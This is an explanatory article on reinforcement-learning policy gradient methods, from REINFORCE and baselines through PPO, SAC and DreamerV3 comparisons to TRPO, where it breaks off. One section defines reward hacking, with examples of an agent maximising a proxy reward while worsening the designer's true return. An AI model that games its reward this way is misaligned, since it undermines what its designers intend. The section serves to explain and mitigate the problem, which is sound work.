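# Policy gradient methods and reward hacking without auxiliary constraints

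## What a policy gradient method is and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to receive more, without being shown the right action. Policy gradient methods are one family of algorithms for making that change, and engineers use them to train robot controllers, game players and language models.

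The usual first exercise is balancing a pole hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a short track. Many times a second, the agent observes the state (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and its rate of change) and picks an action, a push to the left or right. It then receives a reward, say 1 for every step on which the pole is still up. An episode ends when the pole falls or after 500 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so an agent that drops the pole after 80 steps has a return of 80. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying the reward *t* steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a little below 1. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) repeats the rule of thumb that the agent then looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, or 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

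The policy is the rule that turns a state into action probabilities, for instance 70% left and 30% right when the pole leans slightly left. It is usually a neural network with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Peters and Bagnell, in *Policy Gradient Methods*, define a policy gradient method as one that adjusts the policy's parameters directly, whereas value-function approaches derive a policy from estimates of how good states and actions are.

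### The REINFORCE gradient

To improve the policy, the agent needs to know how expected return changes with the weights. That looks hard, because the return depends on the physics of cart and pole, which the agent does not know. A short derivation gets round the problem. Write $\tau$ for a whole episode, $R(\tau)$ for its return and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for its probability under the policy. Then expected return is

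$$J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau), \qquad p_\theta(\tau)=P_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

where $P_0$ gives the starting state and $P$ the environment's response to each action. For any probability, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. So

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\left(R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right)$$

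The last step works because the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and $P_0$ and $P$ do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. The agent can therefore estimate the remaining gradient by acting, without knowing $P_0$ or $P$. It runs some episodes, finds the change in weights that would make each action more likely, multiplies that change by the return, and averages the results. It then takes a small step in the direction of the average.

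This is the REINFORCE algorithm from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it is proportional to that gradient when all weights have the same learning rate. Most of the paper covers tasks where a reward immediately follows each action, but an episodic version handles a single reward at the end of a run.

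Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, put the result in the form now known as the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. (The same discounted count over state-action pairs is the policy's occupancy measure.) Changing the weights also changes which states the cart passes through, but the formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$, so there is no need to estimate one.

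The formula averages over states that the current policy visits, so plain REINFORCE is on-policy. Episodes from an older policy give a biased gradient unless the algorithm reweights them, and reweighting adds noise. The gradient is also local. It describes the effect of a very small step well, but after a large step the policy visits different states, which the old data may barely cover.

### The update for a softmax choice

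The gradient is easiest to understand in a single decision among a few actions, with the reward arriving immediately. Researchers call this setting a bandit. The policy keeps a score $z_a$ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(a)=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The derivative of $\log\pi(a)$ is then $1-\pi(a)$ with respect to the action's own score and $-\pi(b)$ with respect to the score of any other action $b$. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) spells out the consequence for one draw. If the agent draws action $a$ and earns reward $R$, then with learning rate $\eta$

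$$\Delta z_a=\eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,R, \qquad \Delta z_b=-\eta\,\pi(b)\,R \ \text{ for every other } b$$

and the changes add up to zero. Now average over draws. Action $a$ comes up with probability $\pi(a)$ and gains $(1-\pi(a))\,r(a)$, where $r(a)$ is its expected reward. Each other action $b$ comes up with probability $\pi(b)$ and costs $a$ an amount $\pi(a)\,r(b)$. Collecting terms gives the exact update:

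$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta z_a)=\eta\,\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr), \qquad \bar r=\sum_b\pi(b)\,r(b)$$

Each action's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) uses the same expression for the true gradient.

Because of the factor $\pi(a)$, the score of an action the policy rarely picks rises slowly, even if its reward is high. For example, a policy might give probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to three actions with rewards 1, 0.5 and 2. The average reward is 0.965, and the scores change by +0.032, −0.042 and +0.010 before multiplying by $\eta$. The score of the action with reward 1 rises three times as fast as that of the best action, because its probability is already 0.90. After the softmax, the probability of the best action falls at first. It starts to recover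 only once the worst action has lost most of its probability, and in a real run the recovery also depends on the agent drawing a 1-in-100 action often enough to learn from it.

### Baselines, advantages and critics

The exact update compares each reward with the average, but a single REINFORCE sample uses the raw reward, so the comparison appears only over many samples. In pole balancing, every return is positive, so every action the agent takes becomes more likely, including the push that tipped the pole over. The agent comes to favor good pushes only because their probability increases more than that of bad ones.

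The cure is to subtract a baseline $b(s)$, a number that may depend on the state but not on the action. Suppose two pushes are equally likely and lead to returns of 101 and 99. Without a baseline, drawing the better push changes its score by $0.5\times101=50.5$, and drawing the worse one changes that same score by $-0.5\times99=-49.5$. The mean is the correct +0.5, buried in swings of about 50 either way. With a baseline of 100 the change is +0.5 on both draws. The mean is the same and the noise has gone. No choice of $b(s)$ can shift the mean, because action probabilities always sum to 1:

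$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl(b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\bigr)=b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)=b(s)\,\nabla 1=0$$

Another cheap saving is to credit each action only with the rewards that came after it, since it cannot have caused the earlier ones.

A baseline may affect learning through more than its effect on variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) tracked fifteen runs on a three-action bandit with the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient by how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities. When the baseline was low, most rewards exceeded it, so most draws made the chosen action more likely. The policies quickly put nearly all their probability on one action, in some runs an inferior one. A high baseline makes the agent less likely to repeat the action it has just taken. Even with the baseline that minimizes variance, this variant can settle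 on the wrong action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that the policy's own expected reward is a safe baseline for the natural policy gradient, and takes up the suggestion that limiting early commitment matters more than reducing variance. These results concern very small problems, and it is not obvious how far they apply to deep networks.

The usual baseline is the state value $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ onwards under the policy. Subtracting it gives the advantage:

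$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

If the policy would keep the pole up for another 60 steps on average, and a push to the left raises that average to 66, then the push has an advantage of 6. In the bandit, the advantage of action $a$ is $r(a)-\bar r$.

The agent doesn't know $V^\pi$, so it has to learn an estimate, usually with another neural network called the critic. The critic also lets the agent estimate the advantage of an action without waiting for the episode to end. Suppose the critic predicts 60 further steps before a push and 64 after it. With a reward of 1 for the step itself and no discounting, the estimated advantage is $1+64-60=5$. The drawback is that errors in the critic now bias the gradient, whereas the sampled return was noisy but correct on average. Sutton and colleagues still considered a learned value function essential, and described REINFORCE without one as much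 slower than methods that have one.

### The other families

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, divides most of the field into value-based, policy-based and model-based methods, and the last of these includes the planners.

A value-based method learns $Q(s,a)$ and needs no separate policy: in each state it takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known example is Q-learning, which after each step nudges its estimate towards the reward just received plus the best estimate available in the next state:

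$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

with $\alpha$ as the step size. The target does not depend on which policy chose the action, so Q-learning is off-policy and can reuse old data. DQN, its deep-network version, learned Atari games from raw pixels by storing past transitions and replaying them at random. The maximum is easy to take over two pushes and expensive over a continuous range of motor forces. It also makes behaviour jumpy: as Sutton and colleagues point out, an arbitrarily small change in one estimate can switch the chosen action, where a small change in a policy's weights changes its probabilities only a little.

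A planning method uses a model of the environment to compare possible futures before it acts. For the pole, a planner could simulate a few hundred sequences of pushes, apply the first push of the best sequence, and plan again from wherever the cart ends up. The model may be given, like the rules of a board game, or learned from data, which Roy calls often challenging. The categories overlap. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, classifies dynamic programming, which computes values from a known model, as a value-based method.

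Actor-critic methods combine the policy gradient and value-based approaches. In *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Konda and Tsitsiklis compare them with actor-only and critic-only methods. Actor-only methods such as REINFORCE estimate each gradient afresh, with high variance, and don't use information from older data. Critic-only methods can approximate the values well without reliably guaranteeing that the resulting policy is near-optimal. An actor-critic method learns both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and changes the actor more slowly so that the critic can keep up. PPO, a very widely used policy gradient method, is normally implemented as an actor-critic method.

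Some algorithms are hard to classify as either policy gradient or value-based. TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, trains its actor to choose the action its critic rates highest. Roy derives it from a policy gradient formula, but *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) counts it as value-based. The result of a comparison between the two families can therefore depend on which one includes TD3.

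### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

So far we have discussed only the reward the agent receives, called the proxy reward. The true reward measures what the designer wants. The agent never sees it, and often nobody has written it down in full.

Opryshko and colleagues define reward hacking one update at a time. Let $J_R$ be expected return under the proxy reward and $J_{R^*}$ expected return under the true one. An update from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ induces reward hacking if

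$$J_R(\pi')>J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi')<J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

Suppose the designer also cares about wear on the motor, and would subtract half a point from the true return each time the cart reverses. One policy keeps the pole up for 400 steps with 40 reversals, so its proxy return is 400 and its true return is 380. An update then produces a policy that keeps the pole up for all 500 steps but reverses 400 times. This raises the proxy return to 500 and lowers the true return to 300.

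An agent can collect a reward that the designer never intended without meeting the definition. Opryshko and colleagues built a small grid world in which the task is to move a box upwards, and one cell gives a spurious 5 points. In the main version, maximising reward requires triggering that cell repeatedly, which pushes the box down. In another version, the agent can collect the 5 points without holding the box back, and the authors want their safeguard to let the agent learn from them.

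The definition concerns expected returns, so a single episode cannot show whether it is met. Applying it also requires measuring the true return, or a better stand-in for it than the proxy. The definition applies to any kind of learner. Other definitions compare the trained policy with a fixed base policy instead of the previous one. A baseline or a critic does not correct a flaw in the proxy, because both estimate proxy return. A better gradient estimate may just lead the agent to exploit the flaw sooner.

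### KL divergence

Several remedies depend on measuring how far a policy has moved, and the standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same actions,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose the old policy pushes left or right with probability 0.5 each, and the new one pushes left with probability 0.9. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not an ordinary distance, and the order of the policies matters. It also depends on relative change. Raising the probability of a left push from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a divergence of 0.005 nats, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.06 gives nearly twelve times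 as much. If the new policy gives any probability to an action that the old one rules out, the divergence is infinite. For a whole policy, the divergence is averaged over the states the policy visits.

### Three failures and four constraints

**Policy collapse** is a loss of performance that the policy cannot recover from through further training. For example, one oversized update might leave the pole policy pushing left with probability 0.999 in every state. The pole then falls almost immediately, so new data cover only the first moments of an episode. The softmax update also nearly stops, because each time the policy samples a left push, that action's score changes by only 0.001 times the learning rate times the advantage. Both proxy and true return therefore drop and stay low.

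**Settling too early** means that the policy becomes nearly certain to choose a mediocre action before it has tried the alternatives properly. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes how this happens in algorithms where each draw of an action adds a roughly constant amount to its score. Drawing the same action several times in a row then shrinks the probability of all the others exponentially. The returns never fall but level off below what the task allows, so it can be hard to tell from the curve alone whether the agent has settled too early or finished learning the task.

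During **reward hacking**, the proxy reward curve still looks normal because the agent may be maximising that reward very well. Collapse and early settling, by contrast, are failures to maximise it.

An auxiliary constraint is any term or limit that an engineer adds to plain reward maximisation. There are four main kinds:

| Constraint | What it does | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | Bounds how far one update may move the policy from the previous policy, often in KL divergence | Policy collapse |
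| Entropy bonus | Pays extra reward for keeping action probabilities spread out | Settling too early |
| Reference penalty | Charges the agent for drift away from a fixed policy, often the starting one | Reward hacking that takes the policy far from the reference |
| Cost limit | Caps a measured quantity, such as reversals of the cart per episode | Reward hacking through behaviour that the designer can name and measure |

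A step limit and a reference penalty often use the same KL formula, but they measure from different policies. A step limit measures from the latest policy at every update, so many small steps in one direction can still take the policy far from where it started. A reference penalty counts that accumulated drift, but it penalizes useful changes along with harmful ones, and Opryshko and colleagues note that keeping a policy near a trusted reference often sacrifices some performance. A cost limit lets the policy change freely within the cap, but it doesn't prevent exploits that nobody thought to measure.

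## Choosing between policy gradient, value-based and planning methods for a control task

When a higher return really does mean a better controller, an engineer choosing a learner cares about the return it reaches, the environment steps and hours it needs, and how much the outcome varies with the settings and the random seed (the number that determines a run's chance events). Researchers have compared these families of methods many times on simulated robots, and their rankings often contradict each other. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how fast the environment produces data.

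### What a step costs

A real robot that acts 20 times a second produces 20 steps of data a second. A simulator that runs thousands of copies of the robot on one graphics card might produce 100,000. The table shows how long three step budgets take at those speeds and at the intermediate speed of a slower simulator.

| Steps | Real robot, 20 a second | Slow simulator, 1,000 a second | Fast simulator, 100,000 a second |
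|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 14 hours | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 50 million | 29 days | 14 hours | 8 minutes |
| 200 million | 116 days | 2.3 days | 33 minutes |

The real-robot column doesn't account for resets, flat batteries or repairs. Even without them, 200 million steps is infeasible on hardware, though easy in a fast simulator.

Learning from the data also takes time. If the learner alternates between acting and updating, total training time is roughly

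$$T\approx\frac{N}{f}+U\,c$$

where $N$ is the number of environment steps, $f$ the steps per second over all copies of the environment, $U$ the number of gradient updates and $c$ the seconds per update. Methods that need fewer steps usually pay with more updates, or with more expensive ones. Suppose PPO needs 200 million steps, and an off-policy learner needs 50 million but spends an extra hour on updates. At 100,000 steps a second, the 150 million steps it saves are worth 25 minutes, so PPO finishes first. At 1,000 steps a second they are worth 42 hours, and PPO loses badly. The break-even point is about 42,000 steps a second.

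### Discarding data and replaying it

PPO is on-policy, so it collects a batch of experience with its current policy, makes a few passes over it and throws it away.

SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 instead store transitions in a replay buffer, as DQN does, and keep learning from them. Robotics researchers usually pick these two to represent the value-based side, since plain Q-learning is impractical with continuous motor forces. Both learn Q-values and train an actor to find actions with high ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, present a fast version of SAC and give the standard target for its critic:

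$$y=r+\gamma\left(\min_{i=1,2}Q_i(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\right),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')$$

The stored transition from $s$ to $s'$ can come from any earlier policy, because the learner samples a new next action $a'$ from the current policy each time it computes the target. The term with $\alpha$ is an entropy bonus. The learner trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because an actor trained against a single critic tends to drift towards actions whose value that critic overestimates. TD3 also uses two critics but has no entropy bonus.

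This target contains the critic's own predictions, so an error about one state spreads to the states that lead to it, and then further back. Fitting a critic to varied old data also requires many updates, which take time and can spread the errors further.

In FlashSAC's published settings, replay reuses each transition far less when many simulated environments run in parallel. With a single environment, FlashSAC makes one update on 512 stored transitions per step, so it draws each transition about 512 times on average. With 1,024 environments, it makes two updates of 2,048 transitions for every 1,024 new ones, or four draws each. PPO commonly makes about five passes over its data. In a fast simulator, replay therefore reuses data about as much as PPO does, and we should expect its advantage in the number of steps needed to shrink.

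Replay still provides variety there. Kim and colleagues trained FlashSAC for a million steps on turning a cube in a simulated robot hand, then collected another million steps with the final policy alone. The replay buffer covered a much wider range of finger movements and cube positions than the final policy's data. They suggest that narrow coverage holds on-policy methods back on robots with many joints. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure how much the wider coverage adds to the return.

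### Results when steps are scarce

Off-policy learners do best when there is only one environment. Kim and colleagues ran about 40 such tasks, mostly humanoids and simulated muscles. PPO did particularly badly, even with 4 million steps against 1 million for the others. FlashSAC outperformed the other off-policy learners and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of small simulated robots, with six seeds each. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned in fewer steps than PPO. The difference was clearest in reaching for a small target, spinning an object with a finger, and getting a two-legged walker to stand. On some tasks all three reached similar final returns, while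 on others SAC or TD-MPC2 kept a lead.

When Hamed and colleagues plotted the same runs against hours instead of steps, PPO often reached a good policy first. It ran on 2,048 copies of the environment, while SAC and TD-MPC2 had one each, so it collected far more steps per minute but learned no more from each one. This is a fair comparison of how people commonly run these algorithms, but it gives little indication of how well SAC could perform with 2,048 copies.

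### Why PPO became the default for simulated robots

PPO is easy to scale up. When one simulator runs thousands of robots, a few steps from each make a large batch of fresh data, which reduces noise in the gradient, and PPO needs no replay buffer. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes PPO as the de facto standard for training robots in simulation before moving them to hardware. It adds that PPO is often the only algorithm that widely used robot-learning frameworks support, so some of its popularity comes from tooling.

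The speed advantage can be very large. For a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) lists these training times on one machine:

| Algorithm | Minutes for the final run |
|---|---|
| PPO | 7.3 |
| TRPO, an older relative of PPO | 7.4 |
| DDPG, the predecessor of TD3 | 29.0 |
| SAC | 34.4 |
| TD3 | 81.8 |

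PPO and TRPO each used 20 million steps, compared with 1.8 to 9 million for the off-policy learners. But they ran at about 45,000 steps a second, some 25 to 50 times faster than the off-policy learners, and PPO finished its whole run in seven minutes. These times are for complete runs, so they don't show how long each algorithm took to reach a given return.

SAC also didn't work well in these simulators for a long time. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) traces this to three mundane causes.

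The first is the range of allowed actions. Some simulated robots come with action limits far beyond any movement they need. SAC scales its random actions to the declared range, so the untrained robot thrashes near its limits. Sabatini and colleagues instead took the limits from the robot's joints and started with small random movements around the default pose.

Timeouts are a subtler problem. Simulators cut episodes off after a fixed time to save computation. If a cart-pole task is meant to continue indefinitely, with a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, the value of a well-balanced pole is about 100. But if the learner treats the cut-off as a fall, the critic's target for the last step is only 1. PPO can correct the target using its current value estimate for the state reached at the cut-off, because it soon discards the data. SAC keeps the transition for a long time, and a stored estimate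 becomes outdated as the critic and policy change. SAC therefore needs to store that state before the reset and recompute its value each time it samples the transition.

Finally, one-step targets propagate reward information back only one step at a time, which is slow on rough ground where a single misstep can end the episode. Summing rewards over five steps before adding the critic's estimate speeds this up.

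With these changes, SAC matched PPO's return on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids. Both algorithms used 8,192 parallel environments and reward functions that other engineers had written for PPO, which made the test harder for SAC. SAC still took more wall-clock time. It made 200 updates for every 20 of PPO's, with larger networks and a lower learning rate. Its results also varied more between seeds.

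Hamed and colleagues found that PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 could all benefit from domain randomization, but none had a consistent advantage. Their results therefore don't support better handling of randomization as another reason for PPO's popularity. A real robot never has exactly the mass and friction of its simulated twin, so engineers vary these properties during training in the hope that the policy will tolerate the difference. The study trained each method with no variation and with four increasing amounts of it, then tested the best run of each on 15 unfamiliar settings close to the original physics and 15 further away. More variation didn't reliably help. In the finger-spinning task, a narrow range worked well even on physics outside that range. All the transfers were between simulations, so the question remains open for hardware.

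### Whether the default still holds in 2026

Fast off-policy learners now match PPO on many tasks and do much better on some. These learners are mainly FastTD3, a version of TD3 built for large numbers of parallel environments, and several algorithms derived from SAC.

Kim and colleagues tested FlashSAC on 25 tasks in GPU simulators. It used larger networks and bigger batches than usual, with few updates, and limited the sizes of weights, features and gradients to keep critic errors from growing uncontrollably. FlashSAC and FastTD3 each ran for 50 million steps, while PPO ran for 200 million, which took about three times as much compute as FlashSAC. On the 15 easier tasks, mostly four-legged robots and simple grippers, FlashSAC matched PPO or did slightly better. On the 10 tasks with humanoids and many-fingered hands, it reached clearly higher returns in less time. FastTD3 was fast but failed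 or did poorly on a number of tasks.

FlashSAC also did well on a real humanoid. The robot walked steadily on flat ground after about 20 minutes of simulated training, compared with 3 hours for PPO, and climbed stairs after 4 hours, compared with nearly 20. I would not rely much on the exact ratios, because Kim and colleagues say in the main text that both methods had identical reward coefficients but list different ones in an appendix table. For example, the penalty for jerky changes of action is 0.5 for FlashSAC and 0.01 for PPO, and only PPO has a penalty of 200 for falling. They explain in the appendix that each learner needed its own weights for stable walking. The experiment therefore compares two training setups that differ in more than the learner.

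Replay has a larger advantage when the simulator is slower. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to sprint, and running the simulator took up most of the training time. TD3 and SAC converged in about 12 hours and covered around 100 metres in 10 seconds. PPO took up to 36–48 hours and covered around 60 metres, with shorter strides. Using fewer simulator steps shortens training in this setting, as the formula predicts. However, TD3 was the project's default learner, and the rest of the method may have suited it.

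PPO still does best in some direct comparisons. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid to imitate 13 recorded movements, such as walking, squatting and hopping, with five seeds per movement. The average return was about 1,530 for PPO, 1,260 for SAC and 1,080 for TD3. Episodes lasted about 900 to 925 steps for all three, so the robot stayed up for about the same time and PPO's higher return came from more reward per step. All three algorithms used the same settings file, which may have suited PPO best.

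Sabatini and colleagues found that SAC outperformed PPO on two humanoids, one of which was also the H1. The robots had to follow speed commands over rough ground, and the group had first fixed SAC to work with the simulator. Two careful groups can therefore rank the algorithms in opposite order on the same robot.

I think PPO remains a sensible first choice for four-legged robots and other simple bodies in a fast simulator, but it is no longer the obvious choice for humanoids and robotic hands. Speed is rarely a reason to prefer one of the new off-policy learners to another. For example, *FastDSAC* (2026) reports that its entropy-based learner took 22.3 hours to train on nine tasks using one graphics card, compared with 20.2 hours for FastTD3.

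### Training inside a model and planning with it

A learned model of the environment can replace some of the real steps. There are two quite different ways to use it, and people often call both "model-based".

DreamerV3 uses its world model only for training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; a version appeared in *Nature* in 2025) describes three networks: a world model that predicts what follows from each action, a critic, and an actor. The world model learns from replayed experience. Starting from a replayed situation, the actor and the world model generate an imagined trajectory of up to 16 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond it. The actor learns from these trajectories with the REINFORCE estimator and an entropy bonus, so DreamerV3 is a policy gradient method trained on imagined data. In the real environment, it samples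 actions from the actor without lookahead.

TD-MPC2, by contrast, uses its learned model to search at decision time. This planning can correct a poor first guess before the agent acts, but every decision requires many model predictions. On a robot that acts 20 times a second, the search has to finish within 50 milliseconds.

Both approaches suffer from model errors, which build up along a trajectory. Suppose a model mispredicts the pole's angle by 0.1 degrees at each step, and the pole's instability makes any existing error grow by 10% per step. After $k$ steps the error is $1.1^k-1$ degrees, which is 0.6 degrees after 5 steps and 3.6 after 16, but 44 after 40.

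Lin, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Plan Value Estimation*, measured how model errors affect learning by comparing the directions of policy gradients computed from real and model-generated trajectories with the same starting states. Large model errors can turn the gradient the wrong way, so the policy learns to do well in the model rather than in the real environment. A common remedy is to keep model-generated trajectories short and start them from real states. Lin and colleagues instead trained a critic to value a whole sequence of actions from a real state, so that the gradient never starts from a model-generated one. On standard simulated robots, with eight seeds, this method needed fewer real steps than other model-based methods, and its final performance was close to that of model-free methods.

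The strongest argument for DreamerV3 is that it works without much tuning. Hafner and colleagues ran it with one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including robot control, Atari games and 3D mazes. They report that it beat specialised algorithms tuned for each domain. It also beat a good implementation of PPO by a wide margin, with PPO's settings also fixed and chosen to do well across all the domains. In Minecraft, it was the only algorithm in the comparison that learned to collect diamonds from scratch, a task with very rare rewards. For someone with an unfamiliar task and no time for tuning, working well with fixed settings matters more than a small lead on a familiar benchmark.

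Kim and colleagues point out that training a model and planning with it add computation to every step, which is a disadvantage when simulated steps need very little. TD-MPC2 may also be hard to speed up by running more copies of the environment, because Hamed and colleagues cite work in which it became less stable as the number of copies grew. The case for a learned model is strongest when data are scarce or slow to collect, as with cameras, slow simulators and real machines.

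If the engineer already has an accurate model, planning is worth trying before any learning. A planner with the true equations of the cart and pole needs no training data and only has to run a search at each decision.

### Picking a first learner

For a task with a few discrete actions, such as pushing a cart left or right, a Q-learning method like DQN is simple and can reuse old data. On a real robot, the limited number of steps makes SAC, a close relative, or a learned model the right choice. In a simulator, the choice depends on speed, so it is worth measuring first. If the simulator runs tens of thousands of steps a second and the body has a dozen joints, PPO will probably produce a usable policy soonest, although it can collapse in very long runs. If the simulator is slow or the body has many joints, a fast off-policy learner is the better choice, provided somebody first checks the action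 limits and how timeouts are handled.

### How far to trust the rankings

Random seeds and implementation details can make one algorithm appear better than another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms. They also found large differences between implementations of the same algorithm, so a performance gap between PPO and SAC may be partly due to their code.

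Five seeds are often too few to compare two learners. If each learner's final return has a standard deviation of 200 between seeds, then with five runs each, the standard error of the difference in their averages is $\sqrt{200^2/5+200^2/5}\approx126$. A lead of 150 could then easily be luck.

Agarwal and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), re-examined results on a set of Atari games and found that some published conclusions changed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty. They recommend reporting confidence intervals and averaging the middle half of the runs so that a few extreme scores don't determine the result.

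Which runs a plot shows can matter as much as how many. Hamed and colleagues plot return against hours, with the best of six runs in bold and the other five as faint curves. The faint curves are more useful to an engineer who can do only one run. Kim and colleagues plot confidence intervals but don't report how many seeds they are based on.

Uneven tuning is harder to spot. Researchers who propose a method know it well and want it to work, while the baseline may get default settings. FlashSAC and DreamerV3 both won comparisons run by their own developers. However, Kim and colleagues used one FlashSAC configuration within each type of simulator, changing only the discount factor, and let the baselines have settings tuned to each task. Sabatini and colleagues also claim a single configuration for all their robots, but their appendix lists separate entropy settings for the two humanoids, for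 both PPO and SAC. This hardly undermines the result, but it means a new humanoid may need some tuning.

A large effect with a clear mechanism deserves more trust than a narrow lead. Replay saves steps when there is only one environment, and this is one of the most solid findings in the field because different groups have found it on different tasks and the reason is clear. It is much less certain whether SAC or PPO gets a higher final return on a particular humanoid. If a project depends on the answer, the best evidence is a small trial on the actual task, with the same reward and tuning effort for each learner and at least five seeds. Plotting every run against both steps and hours will also show how often each learner fails outright, which an average can hide.

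## Limiting how far each update moves the policy

A policy gradient method learns from data that its current policy collects, so a bad update harms both the policy and the next batch of data. After too large a step, a supervised learner can still use the same labelled examples to recover, and SAC still has its replay buffer, but PPO has only the new data that the damaged policy collects.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the resulting loop, in which an unlucky batch leaves the policy earning little reward, and the next gradient, computed from those poor samples, makes it worse. Whether the policy recovers depends on how often it still tries good actions. In cart-pole, a batch of 2,000 steps contains about 200 right pushes to learn from if the policy still pushes right 10% of the time, but only about two if it pushes right 0.1% of the time.

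A small learning rate helps, but it limits the change in the network's weights, and the same change in weights can have very different effects on behaviour. Many robot policies draw each motor force from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network computes. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means that differ by $\Delta\mu$,

$$D_{KL}=\frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

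Early in training, with $\sigma=1$, an update that shifts the mean by 0.1 moves the policy by 0.005 nats. Later, when $\sigma$ has shrunk to 0.1, the same shift moves it by 0.5 nats. A learning rate that was safe at the start can therefore become unsafe as $\sigma$ shrinks. Step limits address this by measuring the change in the policy's action probabilities.

### TRPO

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the return of a new policy $\pi'$ in terms of the old policy's advantages:

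$$J(\pi')=J(\pi)+\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a)$$

The learner can't use this directly, because $d^{\pi'}$ measures how often the new policy would visit each state, and the new policy hasn't run yet. TRPO replaces $d^{\pi'}$ with $d^\pi$, the old policy's state visits, which gives the surrogate objective $L_\pi(\pi')$. The surrogate has the same value and gradient as the true return at the old policy, but becomes less accurate as the new policy visits different states.

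The paper bounds the error:

$$J(\pi')\ \ge\ L_\pi(\pi')-C\,\max_s D_{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi'(\cdot|s)\bigr),\qquad C=\frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. If an update raises the right-hand side, the true return cannot fall. But the bound is extremely cautious. With $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ is $39{,}600\,A_{\max}$. Other inequalities in the paper imply that an update with a maximum KL divergence of $D$ can raise the surrogate by at most $200\sqrt{D}\,A_{\max}$. The gain can exceed the penalty only if $D$ is below about 0.000026 nats, so the guarantee covers only minute steps.

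TRPO therefore keeps the idea and gives up the guarantee. It solves

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_{old}(a|s)}\,A(s,a)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\Bigl(D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_{old}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\bigr)\Bigr)\le\delta$$

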